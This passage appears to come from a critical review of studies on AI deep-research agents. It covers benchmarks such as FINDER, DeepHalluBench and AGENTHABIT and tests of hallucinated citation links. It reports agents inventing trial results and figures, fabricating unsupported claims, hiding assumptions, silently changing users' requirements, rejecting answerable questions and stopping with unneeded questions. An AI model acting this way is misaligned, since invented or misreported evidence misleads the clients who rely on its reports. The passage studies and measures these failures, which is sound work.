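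*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* covers agents that write reports from web sources, which is closer to what consultants do. The OPPO team's test, FINDER, has 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, with 419 checklist items for the reports. From about 1,000 reports, the team derived 14 types of failure and classified each as a failure of reasoning, retrieval or generation (writing the content).

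Writing accounted for over 39% of failures and retrieval for over 32%. Among the writing failures, the team singles out strategic content fabrication, which is content that looks professional but is unsupported. The 39% includes other writing failures, so it is an upper limit on the share due to fabrication. Like the 13% for GPT-5.4, it is a percentage of failures rather than reports.

An agent can understand a task well and still write a bad report. The OPPO team scores each group of failures as 100 × cos(E/100 × 90°), where E is the number of failures across the 100 tasks, so scores range from 100 for no failures to 0 for 100 failures. Kimi K2 scored 93.54 for reasoning and 20.28 for writing, which works out to 23 reasoning failures and 87 writing failures.

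Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research appears to do much better, scoring 89.80 for writing (29 failures). But its three group scores average about 92, while the results table lists the average as 72.89. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, which weakens the team's claim that Gemini is consistently good at all three stages.

Five language models read records of the agents' runs, analysed what had gone wrong in each and proposed categories of failure. After merging similar proposals, the team had 51 categories, which it reduced to 14 over three rounds. In each round, three human experts independently labelled a sample of 24 or 54 records, then spent about five hours discussing their disagreements and refining the definitions. The team then tried the categories on 36 records from two agents it had not used before and did not need to add any categories.

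This is reasonable evidence that the 14 categories cover most of what goes wrong, but weaker evidence for the percentages. The experts labelled only a small sample of the records, and their agreement shows that people can apply the definitions, not that the models applied them correctly to the rest. The team had also given the models examples of failures from earlier research, which may have made them more likely to find the same kinds again. The 39% suggests that writing is a major source of failures, but it is too uncertain to treat as a precise share.

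| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Fabrication as a share of failures in GPT-5.4's trajectories | 13% |
| Fei and colleagues | Runs with invented results, per 100 runs | 3 to 36, depending on the system |
| Fei and colleagues | Runs with invented or untraceable evidence, per 100 runs | 13 to 61, depending on the system |
| The OPPO team | All writing failures, including fabrication, as a share of failures | Over 39% |

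### The model and the software around it

Fei and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem lies in the models, because the same failures recur in all eight systems. Their experiment can't separate the effects of the model from those of the software very well. Several models ran in Claude Code, but no model ran in more than one kind of software, so the researchers never saw what happens when only the software changes.

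Others have compared the same model in different programs, with mixed results. Lau and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in three open-source programs and got nearly identical scores, from 52.9 to 53.2. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference on 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their business. The same model scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code, the best of the 14 combinations tested, but 53.45 in Codex. Both studies measured overall quality, not how often agents made up figures, so it remains unclear how much the software affects that.

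Better software might prevent some cases. Fei and colleagues suggest that when an agent calls its result uninterpretable, the system could refuse to release the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. A similar rule could have blocked the eblasakimab results, since no document in the trajectory supported them. Such a rule would not help when an agent never notices a problem.

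Companies may not know how often their own agents invent figures. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products and found that 70% relied on developers to test them as a side task. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging the results, and 63% had little confidence that a model update improved their product. Such a company could, without noticing, switch to a model that invents more figures.

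### What else an agent can do

An agent that can't find a figure has several options besides inventing one.

| Response | Example | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Search in another way | GPT-5.4 requests a list of ASLAN's filings | Nothing yet, because the list is empty |
| Stop and ask | Qwen3.7-Max asks what the user wants next | A question but no report |
| Leave the gap and explain it | Lau and colleagues suggest this for eblasakimab | An incomplete table with a visible gap |
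| Use an estimate and disclose it | GLM-5.2 uses data on other oils for argan oil | A complete result with a stated weakness |
| Continue with whatever is available | GPT-5.4 builds the bond sheet from one filing | A sheet without most of the data |
| Invent the figure | GPT-5.4 fills in the drug's trial results | A table that looks complete |

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, studied which of these responses different models tend to choose. They ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, three times each, for 4,644 runs in total. Another language model played the user and could answer questions. The researchers described each model's habits on 23 scales, one of which covers how the agent handles missing information. That scale runs from asking the user and waiting for an answer, through stating an assumption and continuing, to making the assumption without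 mentioning it.

GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller versions, mostly stated their assumptions. Qwen's and Google's models often neither asked the user nor said what they had assumed. Song and colleagues give the example of a person without a car who books accommodation based on a travel plan, then discovers that the plan requires driving. When a user's requirements conflicted, GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and suggested an alternative, while Qwen's and especially Google's more often changed a requirement without making this clear.

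A smaller Qwen model assigned these labels without information about which model had produced each run. Its labels matched the majority label from three human annotators in 83.5% of the 364 cases that had one, though these cases came from only 17 runs. This agreement is high enough to support claims about broad differences between model families, but not about small differences between individual models.

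These tasks mostly involve missing information about the user. A traveller can easily say whether she has a car, but a banker who asks for a drug comparison probably doesn't know the trial results. Models may still handle the two kinds of gap in similar ways. Qwen3.7-Max invented the most results in Fei and colleagues' study, and Qwen models were among those most likely to hide their assumptions. Two Claude models invented the fewest results, and larger Claude models usually disclosed their assumptions. These are different tests and their results match only loosely, but they suggest that a model's behaviour in simple tasks might be a useful warning about its research.

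Observing how a model behaves is more reliable than asking it. Song and colleagues found that models' descriptions of themselves matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the scales. Instructions changed some habits easily and others hardly at all, so telling an agent in its prompt to disclose its assumptions may not work.

Stopping to ask the user a question can also make an agent fail when no user is there to answer. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 203 research tasks in Chinese and English about companies, markets, government policy and everyday life. Each agent was scored on the weighted share of requirements that its final report met, and the best, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4%. The paper lists "premature clarification" as a common way for unattended runs to fail, since an agent that stops to ask a question may have no report to score.

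In Fei and colleagues' study, Qwen3.7-Max started a program to forecast solar radiation in India, wrote that it would check the results, and ended with a question about what the user wanted it to focus on next. Nobody answered, the system shut the program down, and the agent scored 0. In another task, the same model stopped after about a minute with only an outline and a message that it was ready for the next instruction. That run also scored 0, while the weight-gain study with made-up data scored 0.21 out of 1.

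Neither Qwen run deserved a good score, because the agent wasn't asking about anything it needed to know. But a grader that looks only for a finished report would also give a low score to an agent that stopped to ask a sensible question. Training or choosing agents by their scores on such tests would do little to encourage them to stop and ask.

Graders can reward agents for being honest about gaps in the evidence if they plan for it. Wang and colleagues wrote some of their tasks to test whether agents admit that evidence is missing, justify their estimates or state the limits of their answers. The bankers' criteria also cover whether a document discloses its assumptions and data sources. GPT-5.4 did best on these criteria among the models Lau and colleagues tested, but it met only 53% of them.

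GLM-5.2 had to estimate the climate impact of producing argan oil but couldn't find out how much electricity the presses use. It substituted a range based on rapeseed and coconut oil and disclosed this in its list of limitations. That is far more honest than the eblasakimab case, since a reader can see the weak point and look for a better figure. Fei and colleagues still count the run as a failure, because the agent had not tried any of the standard databases that hold such figures.

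## Six deep-research agents traced step by step

Fei and colleagues could read every step of their agents' work because they ran the agents themselves. Users of commercial deep-research products see only what the web page displays. Zhan and colleagues used these displays to trace five commercial products, from Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and xAI (Grok), along with an open-source agent from Salesforce. Their test, DeepHalluBench, published in January 2026 and since revised, consists of 100 research tasks and a method for checking every step an agent takes on them.

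### From a web page to a list of claims

The researchers extracted whatever plans, search queries, web addresses, interim summaries and citations each product showed on its web page. Grok doesn't show its planning, and only Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce gave enough detail for the researchers to follow an error from one step to the next.

A language model then divided the text into claims, which state a finding, and actions, which state what the agent will do next. For example, "Meta has roles in Menlo Park and Seattle" becomes two claims, because one could be true and the other false. The model also split the user's question into separate conditions. Two people checked 20 trajectories by hand, which contained about 286 claims and 155 actions per trajectory.

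The model left out opinions and anything hedged with a word such as "likely" or "may". It would count the statement that a method improved performance by 15%, but not the statement that it "likely" did so. The 15% could be invented in either case, so an agent that hedges its fabrications appears to fabricate less than it does.

Software looked for support for each claim, first in the documents the agent had cited for it and then in everything the agent had retrieved. It cut the documents into passages of 15 sentences and selected the five that best matched the claim. A small model that judges whether one text follows from another accepted the clearest cases, and a larger language model decided the rest. A claim needed only one supporting document. In interim summaries, the larger model could also accept claims that were common knowledge or reasonable conclusions from earlier, supported claims.

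Two rates come out of this check. Let N be the number of claims checked, F the number that no retrieved document supports, and M the number that some retrieved document supports but the cited one doesn't:

- Fabricated share = F / N
- Misattributed share = M / N

Suppose an agent writes 40 claims, each with a citation. The cited pages support 31 of them. Other pages the agent retrieved support another four, and nothing supports the last five. The fabricated share is 5/40, or 12.5%, and the misattributed share is 4/40, or 10%. A reader who opened every cited page would find nine unsupported claims, but couldn't tell which four came from other pages the agent had retrieved.

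Zhan and colleagues call both of these grounding errors. DeepHalluBench covers three other types as well.

| Type of error | What the researchers look for | Example in a comparison of unemployment in Spain and Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Claims without support, or with the wrong source | The report gives a rate that is on none of the retrieved pages |
| Noise-induced | Relevant material that the agent retrieved but didn't use | The agent finds a revised rate for Spain and reports the old one |
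| Intent | Irrelevant steps, and conditions in the question that no step addresses | The agent never looks for data on Portugal |
| Propagation | Planned steps that rest on an earlier unsupported claim | The agent searches for the second edition of a survey it invented |

### How many claims had no support

Between 10% and 15% of the claims were fabrications in this sense. Perplexity had the lowest share, Grok the highest and OpenAI the second highest. Misattributed claims made up between 7% and 21%. Salesforce's agent fabricated little but misattributed far more claims than the others.

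An editor would fix these two faults differently. Most of what Salesforce's agent wrote came from a page it had retrieved, so an editor with the trajectory could find that page and correct the footnote. If a claim has no support anywhere, the editor has to do new research or delete the claim.

A "fabricated" claim can still be true. For example, the agent may have correctly reproduced a company's founding date from its training data, or taken the claim from a page that the product didn't display. So the result doesn't mean that 10 to 15% of the claims were false.

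The checking software makes mistakes too. Zhan and colleagues tested it on two standard sets of human-labelled claims, and it was right about 95.2% of claims about Wikipedia articles and 87.3% of scientific claims. Its error rate of 5 to 13% is close to the 10 to 15% fabrication rate it is supposed to measure. If it wrongly rejected 5% of sound claims, those errors alone would account for roughly a third to a half of the reported fabrications. But the researchers told it to accept claims in ambiguous cases, so it may also have missed some fabrications.

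They also had two people with training in language processing check the 20 trajectories in full, which took 25 to 50 hours each time. The annotators disagreed with the software on 71% of items in the first round, about 46% in the second and about 4% in the third. The last figure is encouraging but probably too low, because the researchers rewrote the software's instructions after each round and seem to have used the same 20 trajectories throughout. A ranking of the products based on differences of a few percentage points would be hard to defend.

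The tasks are also harder than most. The researchers started with 322 questions from three existing collections and ran two other open-source agents on them. They kept 75 of the questions on which those agents made the most errors, then added 25 that have no answer. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it gives little indication of how often the products go wrong on ordinary requests.

Half of the tasks ask for a report and half for a short answer. Fabrication was more common in short answers, where an agent that lacks the information can't write about something related instead. Misattribution was more common in reports, which contain many more citations. Misattribution is therefore a larger part of the problem for consultants who use these products to write reports than the overall averages suggest.

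### Questions without an answer

The 25 unanswerable questions directly test whether a system reports that it has found nothing. Zhan and colleagues made them from questions in BrowseComp, a collection of puzzles in which several obscure clues lead to one short answer. They changed one detail in each puzzle so that no answer fit all the clues, then spent about half an hour per question confirming this.

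In one original question, the agent has to identify the first footballer from his country to play in the English Premier League, and one clue is that he was born under the sign of Taurus. The altered version changes Taurus to Scorpio. An agent can still find the player from the other clues, but it then has to notice that his birthday doesn't fit. Some of the altered questions are obviously absurd, such as one in which a witness at a murder trial is between one and two years old.

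Salesforce's agent rejected 80% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen's rejected 72%, while Gemini rejected none. But those two agents failed to answer any of the 25 answerable BrowseComp questions included for comparison.

| System | Unanswerable questions rejected (of 25) | Answerable questions answered correctly (of 25) | Answerable questions rejected (of 25) | Wrong answers (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
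| Gemini | 0 | 3 | 7 | 40 |
| Grok | 2 | 6 | 3 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 7 | 4 | 32 |
| Perplexity | 8 | 4 | 13 | 25 |
| Qwen | 18 | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Salesforce | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The last two columns follow from the overall rate at which each system reported that there was no answer. They could be off by up to three questions, because the researchers ran each question twice and counted it as a success if either run succeeded.

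A system can improve its score on unanswerable questions just by rejecting more questions of every kind. Salesforce's agent rejected 20 of the 25 answerable questions and 20 of the 25 unanswerable ones, so a user couldn't infer from a rejection whether an answer existed. A program that rejected all 50 would get half of them right, while Salesforce's agent had the best overall score of the six systems at 40%.

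Zhan and colleagues say that only OpenAI and Perplexity could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. This is plausible for OpenAI, which rejected seven unanswerable questions and about four answerable ones, though these numbers are very small. But Perplexity rejected more of the answerable questions than of the unanswerable ones.

They call Salesforce and Qwen over-conservative, which seems a little unfair. BrowseComp questions are very difficult, and a system that has searched and found nothing ought to say so, even if the answer exists. Salesforce's agent gave ten wrong answers, while OpenAI's gave 32 wrong and seven right. The better agent depends on whether the user can check the answers. A football fan can look up a birthday in a minute, but a department that has commissioned a review because it lacks the expertise may be better served by an agent that admits it found no answer.

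All six systems were available by 2025, but newer models don't necessarily abstain more often. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested simpler search agents on questions that their search tool could not answer. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, both among the strongest models available, abstained in only 1.4% of cases. That rose to 3.2% when the tool reported that it had no answer, and to 17.3% with an instruction in the prompt.

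Three smaller models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku 4.5, reacted in the opposite way. On average, they abstained in 24.4% of cases at baseline, 32.3% with the prompt and 83.7% when the tool refused. Their share of wrong answers fell from 64.5% at baseline to 10.5% with the refusals. Wrong answers and abstentions made up only 89% of baseline cases, and the models presumably got some of the rest right from memory. Sonnet and Opus may have done so more often, so their low abstention rates don't show how often they were wrong.

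### Whether early errors cause the later ones

An agent builds each round of research on summaries of the previous round, so an early mistake could spoil everything after it. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which this happened. The task was to find a snooker match from clues about the players' scores, the year the loser turned professional and the referee's career, and then to add up the points.

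The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel, before checking the clues. It called the match a strong candidate and looked up when Zhao had turned professional. The year, 2016, fell in the right range, so the agent counted this clue as solved, although the clue was about the loser and Zhao had won. It then spent several steps on the referee, couldn't confirm the date it needed, and kept the same match to the end without looking for another.

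Zhan and colleagues looked for chains like this in the trajectories of the Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce agents. They linked two errors if the later one followed logically from the earlier one, or if an action rested on an unsupported claim. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain were in the first third of the trajectory. The researchers take this as a sign that early mistakes make later steps more vulnerable.

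This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first error in a chain precedes the others by definition and so tends to be early whatever the cause. If errors were spread evenly over a trajectory and paired at random, the earlier error of each pair would fall in the first third about 56% of the time (5/9). In longer chains the share would be higher. Salesforce's agent made more than 40% of its errors in the last third, compared with the 33% expected from an even spread.

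The researchers' own measure also suggests that unsupported claims rarely propagated, since only 0.2 to 1.8% of planned steps rested on an earlier one. For trajectories of 155 actions, that ranges from about one step in every three trajectories to about three steps in each. By comparison, a trajectory with 286 claims would contain roughly 29 to 43 fabricated ones.

Most of the fabricated claims can't plausibly come from so few misdirected steps. This measure would miss cases where an agent copies an invented claim from one summary into the next without changing its plan. Still, the numbers don't support the idea that errors mainly compound, even though Zhan and colleagues, in their conclusion, list propagation among the main causes of failure. It seems more likely that agents make most unsupported claims afresh as they summarise what they have read, and that an error only occasionally sends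 the whole search in the wrong direction. Such an error can ruin the result, as it did in the snooker task.

*DeepRewind* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much undoing early mistakes helps. The system revisits conclusions that an agent reached too soon and repairs the steps that depend on them. With GPT-4o on one set of 100 tasks, it raised precision, the share of reported findings that are right, from 55.8% to 58.7%, so about 41% were still wrong. Recall, the share of expected findings that the agent reported, rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Gains on a second set were similar. The repairs sometimes leave an outdated conclusion in place, so early errors probably do more harm than these gains suggest.

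The study with the snooker match also shows when agents tend to go wrong. Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 trajectories by running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two agent programs on 465 tasks. They divided each trajectory into stretches with a single purpose, such as searching or comparing candidates. Language models suggested which stretches contained errors, and seven experts, who each spent more than 300 hours on this, made the final decisions.

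The agents made errors in 2.9% of the stretches they spent searching, 60.5% of those spent deciding between candidates, and 51.8% of those spent writing the final answer. The definition of an error explains part of this gap, since a failed search or a tentative guess doesn't count until the agent relies on it. But the agents clearly had more trouble judging what they had found than finding it, so a better search engine would leave most of these errors in place.

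Agents can reach a correct answer through flawed research. The experts found errors in 36.9% of the runs that succeeded, compared with 97.3% of those that failed. Even if a client spot-checks a report's conclusion and finds it correct, the evidence behind it could still have a gap.

In systems with subagents, a subagent's error can also pass to the lead agent. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors in the final reports of three such systems, including Nvidia's AI-Q. Most errors began with the lead agent, mainly at the last stage, when it attached sources to what it had written. A substantial share started with subagents and reached the report unchanged. In AI-Q, 70% of the errors were faulty citations by the lead agent, and in MS-Agent 99% were.

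It is difficult to find the exact step where a run went wrong, even with the full record. Zhan and colleagues gave a language model the trajectories for the 50 short-answer questions, with the detected errors marked, and asked it to identify the earliest error that led to each wrong answer. It most often chose an invented claim in an interim summary. In some runs it found no error before the final answer, which the product had made up, much as GPT-5.4 did with the trial results for eblasakimab.

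Such verdicts should be treated with caution. When Wang, Feng and colleagues tested language models on finding the first error in a trajectory, the best combination of model and software was right in 24.1% of cases, and in 12% of the harder ones. Their task was harder than the one Zhan and colleagues set, because their models weren't given a list of detected errors. But the DeepHalluBench prompt stated that the final answer was wrong and asked the model to work backwards, which makes it easy to find a step to blame.

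### Evidence that agents find and don't use

Agents also retrieve a lot of material that they never use in the report. To measure this, Zhan and colleagues sorted the retrieved passages into groups by topic and ranked the groups by relevance. The penalty for ignoring a group is S × L / R, where S is the number of passages in it, R is its rank and L is the number of less relevant groups that the agent did use. For example, if an agent ignores the second-ranked group, which contains three passages, but uses four lower-ranked groups, the penalty is 3 × 4 / 2, or 6. The researchers compared the total with an estimate of the worst possible penalty. Grok and Perplexity did worst, and Salesforce did better, perhaps because it retrieves less.

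The agents used fewer passages from later in their research, even when the later searches had found more relevant pages. Zhan and colleagues call this an anchor effect and suggest that agents start to overlook new information once early findings have filled their context windows. A less worrying explanation is that some late searches only confirm earlier findings, and so add nothing to the report.

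The consequences depend on what the late pages contain. If a statistics office revised a figure and the agent found the revision in its last search, the report may still give the old number. The old number and its source would both be real, and readers could not tell from the text that the figure had been revised.

Agents were also more likely to ignore evidence that appeared only once or twice. Among the most relevant quarter of groups, they ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. The gap was between 6 and 12 percentage points in each of the six systems, although the small groups were almost exactly as relevant as the large ones. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents prefer information they see repeatedly.

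Their counting method could produce much of this gap by itself. A group counts as used if the agent used any one of its passages, so larger groups are more likely to count. If an agent picked each passage with a probability of 10%, regardless of its content, it would ignore 90% of single passages and about 73% of groups of three. The agents may therefore have no preference for repetition.

Either way, a fact that appears on one page is less likely to reach the user's report than one that appears on ten. Repetition can be a good reason to trust a fact if the ten pages are independent, but not if they copied each other, as the false McKinsey reference in EY's report on loyalty schemes seems to have been copied from a blog.

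*DRNOISE* (2026), which tests agents with misleading documents, provides more direct evidence of neglect. It closely examines three cases in which GPT-5.4 answered correctly with clean documents but falsely when misleading ones were added. In one case, the agent stopped after two searches, before it had seen enough to settle the question. In the other two, it gave the false answer after retrieving a record that refuted it.

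In one of those two tasks, the agent had to choose a supplier. It retrieved a record of Rook Machining's lateness, retrieved it again in its ninth search, and still chose Rook. It had also retrieved a certificate that pointed to the right supplier. The researchers picked these three runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how common the problem is. But the problem still occurs in a model from 2026, and more searching doesn't necessarily prevent it, since the agent searched more often in this run than in the one it got right.

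### The same agent with a stronger model

If these weaknesses came only from the language model, a better model would reduce them. Zhan and colleagues tested this by running Salesforce's agent on 20 of the tasks with GPT-4o and again with GPT-5, changing nothing else.

| Pattern | With GPT-4o | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Propagated errors in the last third of the trajectory | 43.4% | 42.7% |
| Used material that came from the first third | 38.9% | 39.4% |
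| Correlation between variety of topics and neglected evidence | 0.515 | 0.496 |

Almost nothing changed, and the researchers attribute the patterns to the way the agent organises its work. Their reading of the table is reasonable, but it rests on one agent and 20 tasks. The three figures also measure when errors occur and which material the agent uses, not how many claims it invents, so GPT-5 could have halved the number of fabricated claims without changing them.

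*Who is the Agent to Blame?* comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. The three systems it studies have similar structures, but each has a different dominant type of error. The researchers attribute this to the capability of the underlying models. Both findings can be true if a system's structure affects where in a run errors occur and its model affects which types of error occur. The findings of Fei and colleagues fit this, since some models invented results far more often than others in the same software.

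## Tests of the links that AI systems cite

Zhan and colleagues relied on whatever plans and summaries each product displayed. The links in a finished report are easier to test, because anyone can open them. In a study published in April 2026, Rao and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania automatically tested tens of thousands of these links to find out how many were dead, and how many of those had probably never worked.

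### Two collections of links

Rao and colleagues took their first collection, which they call DRBench, from reports that other researchers had already gathered. In April and May 2025, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave a range of AI systems 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Experts with a PhD or long professional experience wrote the tasks. Rao and colleagues analysed two deep-research agents and eight search-augmented models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

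The researchers give the total as 53,090 links, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number seems to include systems they left out of the analysis. Three of the 13 excluded systems, including Nvidia's AI-Q, had a hallucination rate of 100%, which the researchers took as a sign that these systems had not really searched the web. The rate could also be due to a data error, so the exclusion is sensible.

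For the second collection, Rao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 questions from ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions by experts in 32 fields. They took the resulting 168,021 links from the source lists that each company's search tool returned, not from the text of the answers. The search engine supplies the addresses in these lists, so a language model has little chance to invent one. The ExpertQA results are therefore better evidence about outdated search results than about invented links. The researchers published hallucination rates only for DRBench.

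### From a dead link to a hallucinated one

The software first requests only a page's headers, a short reply that shows whether the page exists. If the site rejects this kind of request, the software requests the whole page. It also identifies itself as an ordinary browser, since many sites block automated requests.

The researchers counted a link as dead if the site returned an error or didn't respond in time. They made an exception for error 403 ("forbidden"), which publishers' sites usually return when they block automated checkers.

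The software then looks up each dead link in the Wayback Machine. A link with an archived copy from any date counts as stale, and one without a copy counts as hallucinated.

| System | Links tested | Dead | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
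| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

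The share of hallucinated links ranges from 3.0% to 13.3%. The four OpenAI models with ordinary search stand out because the archive had no copy of any of their roughly 110 dead links. Rao and colleagues conclude that these models invented all of them.

That may be right, but tracking tags are another possible explanation. ChatGPT adds them to some addresses, including one in PwC's report on vehicle charging. If these links carried similar tags, the archive might not have matched them to pages it had saved.

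In the ExpertQA collection, 8.2% of links were dead. The rate was lowest for business (5.4%) and highest for theology (11.4%). Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate varied more by field than those of the other two models, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Medical organisations often update and reorganise their websites, so many of the dead medical links may once have led to real pages, but a doctor still can't use them to check a claim.

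### Deep research and ordinary search

Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated 4.8% of its links with ordinary search and 13.3% in deep-research mode. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (3.8–5.9% and 12.7–13.9%) don't overlap. But the two products differ in more than the number of searches. The deep-research reports contained seven times as many links, and Google may have given the agent different instructions for citing sources. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent combining material from many pages may blend the pages' addresses into a plausible new one.

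They also pooled the results by type of system and concluded that deep-research agents invent links more often than search-augmented models. The hallucination rate was 10.7% for the two deep-research agents and 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models.

This conclusion depends on Gemini, which supplied 73% of the deep-research links. OpenAI's deep-research agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than the pooled figure for ordinary search and than that of any of OpenAI's own search models (5.4–8.8%). The agent cited more dead links overall than those models, but most were stale rather than invented.

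Rao and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻⁵¹ for the pooled difference, treating every link as a separate piece of evidence. This is good evidence that these two sets of links differ, but it can't establish much about deep-research agents in general, because the sample included only two agents and their results went in opposite directions.

The researchers also suspect that systems citing more sources choose them less carefully. Gemini's agent fits this pattern, with 113 links per report and the highest share of invented links, but OpenAI's agent cited 41 links per report and invented a smaller share than GPT-4.1, which cited about three.

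### Whether the rates are lower bounds

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds, meaning that the true rates are probably higher, but their reasons don't support this very well.

The archive's gaps make the rates too high, because links to some real pages are counted as "hallucinated". The researchers acknowledge these gaps but list them among the reasons for thinking their rates are too low. The error is more likely because Du and colleagues collected the reports in spring 2025, and some of the pages may have disappeared before Rao and colleagues tested the links.

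Another reason they give is that they left out links that returned error 403. To find out what such errors mean, they used a real browser to open 600 ExpertQA links that had given unclear results. Of those with error 403, 99.7% led to a working site. Leaving them out was therefore correct, but it excluded hardly any dead links.

The same test suggests that the main results count some working links as dead. Error 429 means that a site has received too many requests, and 99.1% of the links with this error were live. About half of the links with connection errors also led to a working site. The main method counts both kinds as dead, except for links to the discussion site Reddit in the ExpertQA collection.

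The researchers consider Reddit unimportant in DRBench, where it accounts for only 456 of the 53,090 links. But most of those 456 links came from Gemini's deep-research agent and could make up as much as 4% of that agent's links.

Some errors instead make the count of invented addresses too low. A website may show its home page when a requested page doesn't exist, which can make an invented address look live. An archived error page can make an invented address look stale. Elsewhere in the paper, Rao and colleagues call their estimates "approximate", which is fairer than "lower bounds".

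The archive had copies of 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent (6.6 out of 10.1). If it saves only 65% of the pages that later disappear, gaps in the archive could explain all the missing copies, and the agent may not have invented any of its dead links. The proportions for the two Claude models are almost the same, at 61% and 62%. One would expect this if all three systems invented very few links, but it doesn't prove that they did.

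Gaps in the archive are a much weaker explanation for the dead links from Gemini's agent. Of the agent's links, 18.5% were dead, and the archive had copies of only 28% of those, or 5.2% of all its links. If the archive saves 65% of such pages, about 8% of the agent's links were dead links to real pages (5.2 / 0.65), and more than 10% were invented. The same adjustment gives about 4% invented links for Gemini with ordinary search. The agent's rate is therefore still higher than that of ordinary search, but the low rates for the other systems may be mostly or entirely due to pages that the archive missed.

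### What the rates mean for one report

Taking the published rates at face value, a user can work out how many hallucinated links to expect in a report. OpenAI's agent cited an average of 41 links per report, and 3.5% of 41 is 1.4. The chance of at least one hallucinated link, if the errors are independent, is

1 − (1 − 0.035)⁴¹ ≈ 0.77, or about 77%.

In practice, errors probably cluster, for example when an agent guesses several addresses on the same website. The average would still be 1.4 hallucinated links per report, but more reports would have none and others would have several.

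Gemini's deep research agent cited 113 links per report, and 13.3% of them, or about 15, were hallucinated. With ordinary search, Gemini cited about 16 links per answer, and fewer than one was hallucinated. A consultant who switches from ordinary search to deep research therefore has far more links to check and would find about 20 times as many hallucinated ones.

### Giving the model a link checker

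Rao and colleagues also tested whether models could repair their own links. They wrote a small program, urlhealth, that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, much as they had done themselves. It labels the link live, dead but archived, probably hallucinated, or unknown.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions with this tool available. They could check a link, replace it and check again. Claude typically did this over four rounds and GPT-5.1 over two. Google's software didn't allow Gemini to search and use the tool at the same time, so Gemini wrote its answer first and checked the links afterward.

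| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but the final rates are probably too low. A more detailed table in the paper lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links as dead but archived and another 1.8% as probably hallucinated, for a total of 2.4%. This table may include links that the model proposed and later dropped, but that can't explain why its total for Claude (0.5%) is lower than the 0.8% above.

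The tool also counts a link as dead only if the site returns error 404 ("not found"). It labels links with other errors "unknown", and these made up between 10% and 20% of the links in the models' answers. In the browser test, about 11% of unknown links were dead. If that proportion also held after the repairs, roughly another 2% of GPT-5.1's and Claude's links would be dead, and about 1% of Gemini's. Even then, a model with the tool would give users far fewer dead links than one without it.

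A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse. After up to 14 rounds, 7.5% of its links still didn't work, including 48 that were probably hallucinated. It called the tool and received the warnings, then proposed the same links again. Anyone who relies on such a tool therefore still needs to check the final list of links.

A repaired link doesn't necessarily support the claim it is cited for. If a model writes that retention bonuses save hospitals money and cites an invented page, the tool will prompt it to look for another address. The model might find a study that supports the sentence, or it might link to a hospital's page about recruitment. Both would count as successes in this experiment, which measured whether links work, not what the pages contain.

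### Live links that don't support the claim

In Deloitte's health plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, one link opened a real article on a different subject. Four groups of researchers have measured how often AI systems cite pages that don't support their claims. They fetched the cited pages and had a language model judge each one against the sentence that cited it.

Du and colleagues checked whether the pages cited in the DRBench reports supported the statements they were cited for. A language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) paired each statement with its link, removed duplicates, and classified each pair by whether the page's text supported the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of supported pairs in each report, averaged over the 100 tasks. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model's labels matched human labels for 96% of the pairs that people had marked as supported and 92% of those they had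 marked as unsupported.

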